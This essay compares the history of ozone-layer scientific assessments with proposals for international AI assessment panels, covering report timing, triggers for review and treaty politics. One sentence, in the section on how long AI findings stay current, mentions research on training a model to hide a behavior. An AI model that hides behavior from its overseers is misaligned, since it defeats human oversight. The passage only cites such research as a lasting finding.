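The Trends Panel also found that ozone had declined by 1.7–3% between 1969 and 1986 over a broad band of the Northern Hemisphere that includes most of Europe and the United States. Earlier analysts had missed this. In *Neil Harris*, Brysse (2009) interviewed the chemist, who had done much of the panel's work on ground stations as a doctoral student. Harris agreed that the earlier studies had averaged over all months and latitudes and had given more weight to summer, when ozone varies less. The loss was greatest in winter and at high latitudes, so it did not show up in the averages.

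The Swiss station at Arosa had records from 1926, and he began by simply comparing each month's average before 1970 with its average afterwards. Once he could see the seasonal pattern, he looked for it in other stations' records and worked out proper margins of error.

The satellite data had problems too. NASA's software had set aside extremely low readings over Antarctica. The satellite's diffuser plate, which reflected sunlight into the instrument for calibration, had also deteriorated in orbit. According to Harris, the NASA scientists came to the panel's first meeting believing that their record was probably right. Then a NOAA scientist described how he had calibrated the ground instruments, which worried them enough to check, and by a later meeting they had found the fault.

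Harris thought this was where an assessment improved on ordinary peer review. Journal reviewers may pass a paper whose logic is sound even if they doubt its conclusion, but assessors have to decide whether the result fits everything else they know. They can also ask basic questions of the people who made the measurements. The NASA team needed time between meetings to find its mistake, which is a problem for a panel that wants to work faster.

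### Leaving out what nobody could measure

*Discerning Experts* (2019), which Brysse later wrote with Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and other colleagues, examines scientific assessments of ozone, acid rain and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The book describes how ozone scientists considered reactions on surfaces before 1985 but largely set them aside. The reactions were hard to measure, partly because gases also react on the walls of laboratory vessels. Without reliable rates to use, modelers left the reactions out, which had the same effect on their forecasts as finding that the reactions did not matter.

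In the assessors' defense, they could not have justified a number based on a guessed rate. But they could have listed the missing reactions beside each forecast and explained that these might make the loss much larger. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted assessors in general to worry less about consensus and tell readers more about what experts disagree on or do not understand.

More frequent reports would not have fixed the omission. The Academy issued four estimates in eight years, a faster pace than the ozone panels keep now, and all four left out the same process. An AI panel could make the same mistake by reporting benchmark scores every month while ignoring a danger that no benchmark measures, such as interactions among thousands of AI agents from different companies. The panel would need to maintain a list of what its reports leave out and give someone the job of arguing for additions.

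### The moving date of recovery

The assessments' later errors have been smaller and mostly too optimistic. A common measure of recovery is the year when EESC, a combined measure of chlorine and bromine, returns to its 1980 level. For the middle latitudes, the 2006 assessment gave 2049 and the 2022 assessment gave 2066, so projected recovery was about as far away in 2022 as it had been in 2006.

*The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The last row of the table shows what remains after subtracting the causes the paper quantifies.

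| Cause | Approximate delay (years) |
|---|---|
| A new formula for EESC | 4.4 |
| Methods of estimating banks | 4 |
| Revised lifetimes of some gases | 3.5 |
| Underestimated emissions of carbon tetrachloride | 3 |
| Corrected figures for past concentrations | 1 |
| Other causes | 1 |

Banks are the amounts of a chemical still held in old refrigerators, foam, fire extinguishers and stockpiles. The assessors project them forward one year at a time.

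Emissions = r × bank + d × production

Next year's bank = (1 − r) × bank + (1 − d) × production

Here r is the share of the bank that leaks in a year, and d is the share of new production that escapes in the year it is made. Once production ends, emissions depend only on the bank's size and how fast it leaks, so an error in the estimated size affects projected emissions for decades.

Scientists can estimate a bank by subtracting the amount of a gas that has escaped from the amount ever made, but a small error in either total can cause a large error in the result. If factories had made 10 million tonnes of a gas and 9 million had escaped, the bank would be 1 million tonnes, and a 5% error in the escaped amount would change it by 450,000 tonnes. The 2006 assessors therefore relied on TEAP's counts of the equipment in use. Later research found that the banks were larger than the assessors had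 thought.

Part of the delay came from secret CFC-11 production rather than scientific error, since each projection had assumed that every country would comply with the treaty. But Lickley and colleagues also found that the assessments had consistently underestimated emissions. Two of the five researchers, John Daniel and Guus Velders, had worked on the assessments' projections. The team could check the old forecasts because each assessment had published a date for the same event. Later researchers could not check an AI panel's forecasts this way if the panel wrote only of "rapid progress".

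In 2002 the assessors expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around the middle of the century. In 2006 they moved this to between 2060 and 2075, and their 2022 estimate of 2066 falls inside that range. For most of the world, the assessors expected in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040, well before chlorine does. WMO attributes the recovery to falling chlorine and bromine. It expects rising carbon dioxide and methane to push global ozone above its natural level of the 1960s, mainly by cooling the upper stratosphere and changing how air circulates. In November 2026, after the 2026 Executive Summary was finished, NOAA and NASA scientists still expected recovery later this century.

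The 2022 assessors acknowledged that they could not explain why their models produced a small ozone recovery in the lower stratosphere over the middle latitudes when measurements showed none. They also had low confidence that total ozone had begun to recover anywhere outside the Antarctic.

### The 0.5% assumption

The slowest correction concerns feedstocks, chemicals that the treaty exempts because factories turn them into other products. In the 1990s TEAP estimated that well-designed and well-managed plants lost about 0.5% of what they made, and it expected total losses to shrink by 2000. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, report that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

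By 2010, countries had stopped permitting uses that release carbon tetrachloride, yet emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Scientists eventually raised their estimate of its losses to 4.3% of production. For most other feedstocks, Reimann and colleagues use 3.6%, with 2.5% lost in production, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% when the feedstock is converted into another chemical.

If plants kept losses to 0.5%, EESC in the middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level in 2066. At present rates it would return in 2073, or between 2072 and 2077 given the uncertainties about future production. The 2022 assessors had already calculated that ending feedstock emissions would bring the date forward by almost four years. But for more than two decades, assessors had applied an estimate for well-run plants to all plants. They met every four years during that time, but had no good reason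 to doubt the estimate before they had measurements of the air.

### How old an AI report would be

A four-year cycle suits chemicals whose concentrations change slowly. Between 2016 and 2020, chlorine from the gases that the Protocol controls fell by 15.4 parts per trillion a year. The total drop over those four years was about 2% of all the chlorine in the lower atmosphere, so a government using a four-year-old figure would have been only slightly wrong.

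AI moves much faster. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its new model had reached 41.3%. The best score doubled about four times in a little over a year.

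NOAA's 2026 ozone timetable sets a journal deadline of 1 June and a due date of 31 December for the full report. We can use these dates to work out how far an AI report would lag behind the research. Journal review adds to the lag, as with the paper Reimann and colleagues submitted in July 2025, which was accepted seven months later. The table assumes the same delay for the newest research in the report.

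| Moment | Time since the journal deadline | Time since researchers submitted the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full report due, December 2026 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Parties' yearly meeting, late 2027 | About 17 months | About 2 years |
| Next report due, December 2030 | 4 years 7 months | 5 years 2 months |

An AI assessment on this timetable could have cited only research submitted by about the beginning of November 2025. It would report a Remote Labor Index score of 2.5% seven weeks after Anthropic had published a score of 41.3%. Dropping the journal rule would help, but not enough. If the score rose at a steady rate, the best result by 1 June 2026 would have been about 12%.

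Forecasts can become outdated just as quickly. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. A panel that reported at the end of 2026 and then every four years would not report again until the end of 2030, about three years too late to help governments prepare if the forecast is right. Governments would also want to know before then if the forecast is wrong.

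Some of an AI report would last longer. An explanation of how a model can be trained to hide a behavior would still hold after a new model comes out, as would an account of how a hospital or a power company depends on software. The parties to the ozone treaty allowed for differences in how long findings stay current when they let the methyl bromide and foams committees report every two years. An AI panel could likewise update its capabilities chapter several times a year and its legal liability chapter every two years.

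### Ways to report faster

Yearly reports are the obvious improvement, and both international AI assessments have adopted them, but they are probably still too slow to keep up with AI capabilities. If a panel stopped taking evidence two months before publication, its newest figures would be 14 months old when the next report replaced them. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in less than 14 months.

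Short updates could fill the gap. The International AI Safety Report issued two in autumn 2025, and the ozone scientists have several ways to do something similar. The University of York's *montreal protocol meeting* page explains that the scientific panel's co-chairs must present updated information at the parties' yearly meetings. WMO also publishes a short bulletin on ozone and ultraviolet radiation. The September 2026 issue described the mild ozone hole of 2025, but the much larger 2026 hole peaked one week after the issue came out. Updates therefore need to be published soon after the evidence appears, as well as being short.

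An update on AI capabilities every three months would be reasonable. It could be a few pages long, use the same measures each time, and note what had changed and whether the change affected any conclusion in the last full report. Without that comparison with the full report, officials would have to judge the importance of the new scores themselves.

Answers to single questions take longer but can go deeper. In 1992 the ozone scientists produced a separate report on methyl bromide between two full assessments. When the parties asked about HFC-23 in 2023, the science and technology panels each answered the following year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's list of presentations. The science panel delivered its answer in September, about ten months after the request. An AI panel would have to answer faster when a government must decide whether to restrict a model that a company plans to release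 next month.

Requests for a report on a single question also depend on someone first noticing a problem. The parties requested a report on CFC-11 only after Montzka and his colleagues had published evidence of the new emissions in 2018. The panels' final report, which established what had happened, came out in 2021, about two years after emissions had fallen back.

### When to reopen a finding

A standing trigger would make a panel look again without waiting for a request. The ozone panels have a loose version of this, a standing invitation to report any development they think deserves notice. It worked tolerably for a small community of scientists who meet every year. AI experts disagree so much about which developments matter that a panel might argue for months over whether to report anything.

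Fixed triggers would avoid some of that argument. A panel could commit to publishing a short review within 30 days if, for instance, the best score on a chosen test had doubled since the last report or a government institute found that a widely used safeguard had failed.

The ozone record shows how such triggers can go wrong. A trigger based on the size of the ozone hole would have gone off in 2026, when the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but the cause was a strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger at the chlorine levels of 2000. A trigger based on rising CFC-11 concentrations would never have gone off during the illegal production, because concentrations kept falling, only more slowly. To detect the production, someone would have had to think of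 tracking the rate of decline.

A trigger should therefore start an inquiry without deciding its conclusion. The panel could publish a finding that nothing important had changed. It should also be free to act without a trigger. It would have to revise the list of triggers regularly, because a test that the best models nearly always pass can no longer show a doubling.

### What speed costs

The main objection to quick reports is that they get less checking. The Trends Panel might have trusted a faulty satellite record if it had published after its first meeting. No one could deal with the thousands of review comments on a full ozone assessment in a few weeks. An AI panel that had to retract a hasty warning could lose the trust it would need for the next one.

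The ozone panels partly make up for the wait between assessments by answering narrow, urgent requests without repeating the whole process. Their HFC-23 reports have been careful enough to rule out one explanation and leave two others open. But the panels could work quickly because most of the checking had already been done. The monitoring stations had been running for years, other scientists had tested the method of calculating emissions, and the panels knew the weaknesses of both.

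The full assessments were once somewhat quicker too. According to WMO, scientists planned the 1994 assessment at a workshop in June 1993 and agreed on its summary 13 months later, in July 1994. In between, they sent a draft to 123 reviewers around the world. For the 2026 assessment, 15 months passed between the lead authors' first meeting in York and the meeting in Geneva, and planning had begun the year before. At the 1994 pace, a single team on an AI panel could not quite produce a fully reviewed report every year, but two teams taking turns could.

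The panel could reserve its fullest review for methods and explanations, and let the quarterly updates change only the numbers. Two or three outsiders could check a new test score in a week if they had already agreed on how to run the test. Checking a claim that models had acquired a new kind of dangerous ability would take more people and more time. If the danger seemed urgent, the panel could publish a preliminary warning along with the reviewers' doubts, and set a date for confirming or withdrawing it.

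## Whether the assessments changed what governments did

Governments tightened the ozone treaty soon after several of the major assessments, but this does not prove the assessments caused the decisions. In the same years, companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and the United States was pressing other countries to accept controls. Political scientists still disagree about how much each of these mattered.

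### From the 1985 assessment to the treaty

About 150 scientists spent more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, but their findings did not show governments an obvious emergency. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005) told a US Senate committee that the models of the time predicted no worldwide ozone loss for at least 20 years if emissions stayed level. Benedick had been the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, so he had no reason to play the science down. If emissions kept growing, according to UNEP, scientists expected substantial losses within decades and a recovery that could take centuries.

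Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 based on that forecast. Researchers were still flying aircraft over Antarctica to find the cause of the ozone hole, and they released their first results about two weeks after the signing. According to Benedick, most scientists had until then treated the hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

American politics also created much of the pressure for international controls. A 1977 law let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a substance without proof of harm if the agency could reasonably expect it to damage the ozone layer and endanger people. In 1978, the United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that American producers resented the advantage this ban gave their European rivals, and so had a reason to want the same rules for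 everyone. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 American companies, accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986.

The European Community was the main opponent of strong controls. Benedick recalled that his team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Some members of the Reagan administration also opposed strong controls and suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. They attracted so much ridicule that the dispute reached Reagan, who sided with the negotiators.

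### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

The Ozone Trends Panel began work in October 1986 and reported in March 1988. It found that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had declined most in winter, by 2.3–6.2%, whereas models had predicted a decline of 0.8–2%.

The Ozone Trends Panel rejected earlier claims, based on faulty satellite data, that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone each year. It held human-made chlorine mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole, but wrote that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. Later accounts have blurred the distinction between the two regions. Benedick told the Senate that the panel's report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", while Grundmann wrote that it contained no consensus on causes, which is fair for the northern losses but wrong for Antarctica.

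DuPont changed its position almost immediately after the Trends Panel reported. In February 1988, three US senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and in March its chairman refused. Three weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available (NJIT, *Additional Dates of Interest*). *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) identifies Mack McFarland, a member of the panel, as DuPont's principal science adviser on CFCs, so the company had unusually good access to the evidence.

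The promise was risky. The market was worth $2.7 billion a year, and DuPont thought substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. One promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

*There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe) argues that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, since CFCs were becoming less profitable and regulation would create a market for more lucrative chemicals. The company's research spending fits this reading. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the program in 1986, before there was a treaty (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). These interests help explain why DuPont could afford to change its mind, but they changed little in the three weeks between the chairman's refusal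 and the company's reversal. The report is the best explanation for why DuPont reversed its position in March 1988.

That September the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out, and he too cited the Trends Panel (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)).

### From London to Kigali

The table sets the later decisions beside the findings that preceded them.

| Decision | What the assessments had found | What the parties did | What else was at work |
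|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Human-made chlorine and bromine cause the Antarctic hole; ozone is declining in the north in winter | Agreed to phase out CFCs and halons; added two more chemicals; created an interim fund for developing countries | Chemical companies were testing substitutes together; Europe had dropped its opposition |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ozone is declining in every season in both hemispheres, outside the tropics | Brought the phase-out dates forward; added HCFCs and methyl bromide | Substitutes existed for nearly all uses of CFCs |
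| Vienna, 1995, and Montreal, 1997 | Ozone-depleting gases are building up more slowly, but losses continue | Set caps or phase-outs for every listed chemical in every country | Refrigerators that used hydrocarbons were on sale |
| Beijing, 1999 | Chlorine and bromine in the lower atmosphere have peaked | Limited production of HCFCs; added one more chemical | Rich countries had already stopped making most CFCs |
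| Montreal, 2007 | Recovery will take longer than assessors thought in 2002 | Brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs | HCFCs also warm the climate |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs barely affect ozone but are strong greenhouse gases | Agreed to phase down HFCs | Governments wanted action on climate; companies had other refrigerants |

The assessments' influence is easiest to trace in the run-up to Copenhagen. The 1991 assessment was the first to find statistically significant ozone losses in all seasons. That October DuPont moved its phase-out deadlines to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, three to five years earlier than planned, and gave the new findings as its reason (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991)). The head of the EPA said the government would closely review its own deadlines. A year later the parties chose the same deadlines as DuPont for developed countries.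 The assessment therefore probably influenced governments partly through DuPont, whose announcement showed them that the earlier dates were practical.

Falkner thinks this kind of corporate influence shaped the treaty's whole development after 1987. Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so they relied on chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. This reliance could also slow governments down. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might prove unacceptable, but companies were expanding production and officials wanted to replace CFCs quickly. The parties did not limit HCFCs until 1992.

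The Kigali Amendment is an odd case because the parties restricted HFCs, which the ozone scientists had found nearly harmless to ozone. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, cites projections that HFCs could have added up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and that the amendment will avoid up to 0.2–0.4°C of it. The parties acted on climate science, using a treaty, a fund and panels they had set up to protect the ozone layer.

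### Five explanations

Benedick calls science the "indispensable element" in the treaty's success. In his account, scientists had to work closely with negotiators as well as publish, and governments needed a body of data they all accepted before they could reconcile their positions.

Drawing on more than 35 interviews, Haas attributes the result to an "epistemic community", a network of experts and officials who agreed on the cause of a problem and on what to do about it. The network gathered information, passed it to governments and companies, and sometimes gained control of decision-making channels. It had most effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, whose actions then changed everyone else's options. This explanation depends on whom Haas counts as a member. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the scientists Molina, Rowland and Farman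 alongside Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the community includes the officials who wanted a treaty, its success is weaker evidence that scientists persuaded officials.

Karen Litfin's *Ozone discourses* (1994) gives the central role to "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers and choose what to emphasize. That choice mattered because the 1985 assessment forecast no ozone loss over 20 years if emissions stayed constant, but a disaster over a century if they grew. In Litfin's account, the brokers persuaded governments to take the longer view.

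Parson gives another example of framing in a long reply published by Grist (2011). In 1979 DuPont reported that CFC substitutes were possible, but would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research. Most people took this to mean that replacing CFCs was hardly realistic. The company had done no further research when it repeated the message at an EPA workshop in 1986. This time environmental campaigners and EPA officials presented it as good news, and most people concluded that a few years of work would probably produce usable substitutes at a higher price.

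In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Parson himself gives the assessment more weight. He argues that new research rarely settled the policy debate, because each side could cite the results that suited it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, separate national assessments made this easy. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* brought most of the leading researchers into a single report, and opponents of controls had nothing of similar standing to cite against it. Its sponsors included the European Commission, whose member states were resisting controls.

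Grundmann argues that governments can act before scientists agree. Governments agreed to halve CFC production while the science was unsettled, whereas decades of growing scientific agreement about climate change have not produced comparable cuts. He calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, with a clear solution and measure of success, and climate change a "wicked" one. Pielke (2012) also disputes the conventional story, in which science became certain, the public demanded action, governments agreed on a treaty and companies then invented substitutes.

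### Evidence that separates the explanations

The treaty's date supports Grundmann's view that governments did not wait for proof. It is less of a problem for Parson, whose argument requires an authoritative account of the risk but not a final one. An assessment can establish what scientists know and how uncertain they are, and governments can then argue about whether to take the risk.

A rival theory holds that companies already had good substitutes in 1987, so the treaty cost them little and governments hardly needed persuading. If that is true, all five explanations matter less. The theory fits the economist Scott Barrett's finding that, in theoretical models, countries agree on environmental treaties only when cooperation costs little. Parson traces the story to a 1993 paper that repeated a claim from interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor, that DuPont had a secret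 breakthrough.

Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading CFC substitutes, and compared them with counts for molecules with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Before the treaty was signed in 1987, the counts for the substitutes were low and flat. Afterwards, relative to the comparison group, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%. Patents increased gradually, which suggests that companies had not been hiding breakthroughs before the treaty. A company with one would have rushed to patent it before competitors did. Chemicals that never appeared in consumer products showed much the same rise, so pressure from shoppers probably did not drive it.

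Dugoua reconciles this with Barrett's theory by treating the first treaty as a modest step. Companies expected that they could meet a 50% cut by investing in research. That research made further cuts cheaper, and governments could then agree to them. But her data cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from the Trends Panel's. The increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989, and by then the panel had reported and DuPont had promised to leave the market, so some of the inventors may have been responding to those events.

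The best test of the assessments' influence is to compare American and European companies, which had the same report in 1986. The Americans accepted some international controls, and Parson insists that they did so because of the evidence of risk and "not a bit" because of substitutes. The Europeans kept resisting. The report alone cannot explain this difference. American companies faced a law that could be used against them at home and had already lost the spray-can market, while European companies still had most of their business to protect.

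### The conditions that helped, and whether AI has them

Five firms in four countries dominated CFC production, by Falkner's count (quoted in Grundmann), so negotiators knew whose cooperation they needed. Frontier AI is also led by a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese. But governments could stop a company from making CFCs by closing its chemical plant, while they cannot recall copies of the models that some AI companies publish for anyone to download.

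The ozone treaty also had a powerful sponsor in the United States, whose pressure IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits with bringing Japan and the European Community to an agreement. On AI, the United States is resisting international efforts. It voted against the UN AI Panel's members and declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China is publicly more supportive of international institutions. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025, emphasizing technology sharing as well as safety. Neither government has offered to limit its own most advanced developers under a treaty. The EU wants a global pact, but it has few leading AI companies, so its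 position is closer to that of Canada or Norway in 1986 than to that of the United States at the time.

Governments' positions on AI could change faster than now seems likely. The Reagan administration disliked regulation, and some of its officials tried to remove Benedick, its chief ozone negotiator, from his post, yet it ended up leading the campaign for controls. The Soviet Union joined the treaty during the Cold War, though it had opposed those controls. But CFCs gave neither superpower a significant military advantage. Washington and Beijing both see AI as a source of military and economic power, so each has reason to fear that a shared limit would help the other, especially if the other could cheat.

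Restricting AI would also mean giving up much more than restricting CFCs did, because industry could replace CFCs. Governments hope that AI will speed up medical research, raise productivity and strengthen their armed forces, and no substitute offers all that without the risks. A treaty would not have to restrict all of AI, though. The original Protocol covered only eight chemicals and required cuts that companies thought they could make with some effort. A first AI agreement could be just as limited. It could, for instance, require developers to protect their most capable models from theft.

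Poorer countries had little interest in the ozone treaty at first. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that it was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". The Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person ten extra years to comply, according to the Clinton White House, and the parties added the fund in 1990. China and India joined only after that. Many developing countries fear being left out of AI, so richer countries could offer them computing power, training or access to models in return for accepting safety rules. For ozone, their early agreement was important because hundreds of millions of their citizens were about to buy refrigerators that used CFCs. It matters less at the start for AI, because few of these countries could soon build a frontier model.

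The Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined and threatened to ban imports of goods made with them. Dugoua thinks this is what made the treaty binding, since a country could not profit by staying out and selling to everyone else. Computer chips are the obvious equivalent for AI. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but to stay ahead rather than to reward countries that follow shared rules. A treaty could reserve the best chips for its members. This would work on a small country that has to import chips, but much less well on China, which makes its own. Trained models are even harder to control because a company can send them abroad over the internet.

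### Does good assessment produce agreement?

European governments contributed to the 1985 assessment but resisted its implications for two more years. The parties have also done little about well-supported findings on HFC-23 emissions and on quarantine uses of methyl bromide. Good assessment therefore does not seem to be enough to produce agreement.

Assessments help mainly, but not only, once governments want an agreement. Britain is the best evidence that they can help earlier. Its government was among the most reluctant in 1987. Haas cites the 1987 and 1988 reports of Britain's own ozone review group, and in March 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government hosted a conference in London to urge faster action. That same month, the European Community's 12 members agreed to ban CFCs. ICI was developing substitutes by then, which made the change easier, but Britain had not been looking for a stronger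 treaty when the new findings arrived. Judging by what its chairman told the senators, DuPont had not been looking for a reason to leave the CFC market either.

The treaty already required a 50% cut when DuPont and Britain were deciding whether to go further, so a new report could tip their decision. The American companies that shifted in 1986 had no treaty to comply with, but they faced a serious threat of regulation at home. AI companies and their governments are under much less pressure of this kind, except in the EU. A modest binding rule, even one much weaker than the risks might justify, could therefore increase the influence of AI assessments more than further improvements to the reports would.
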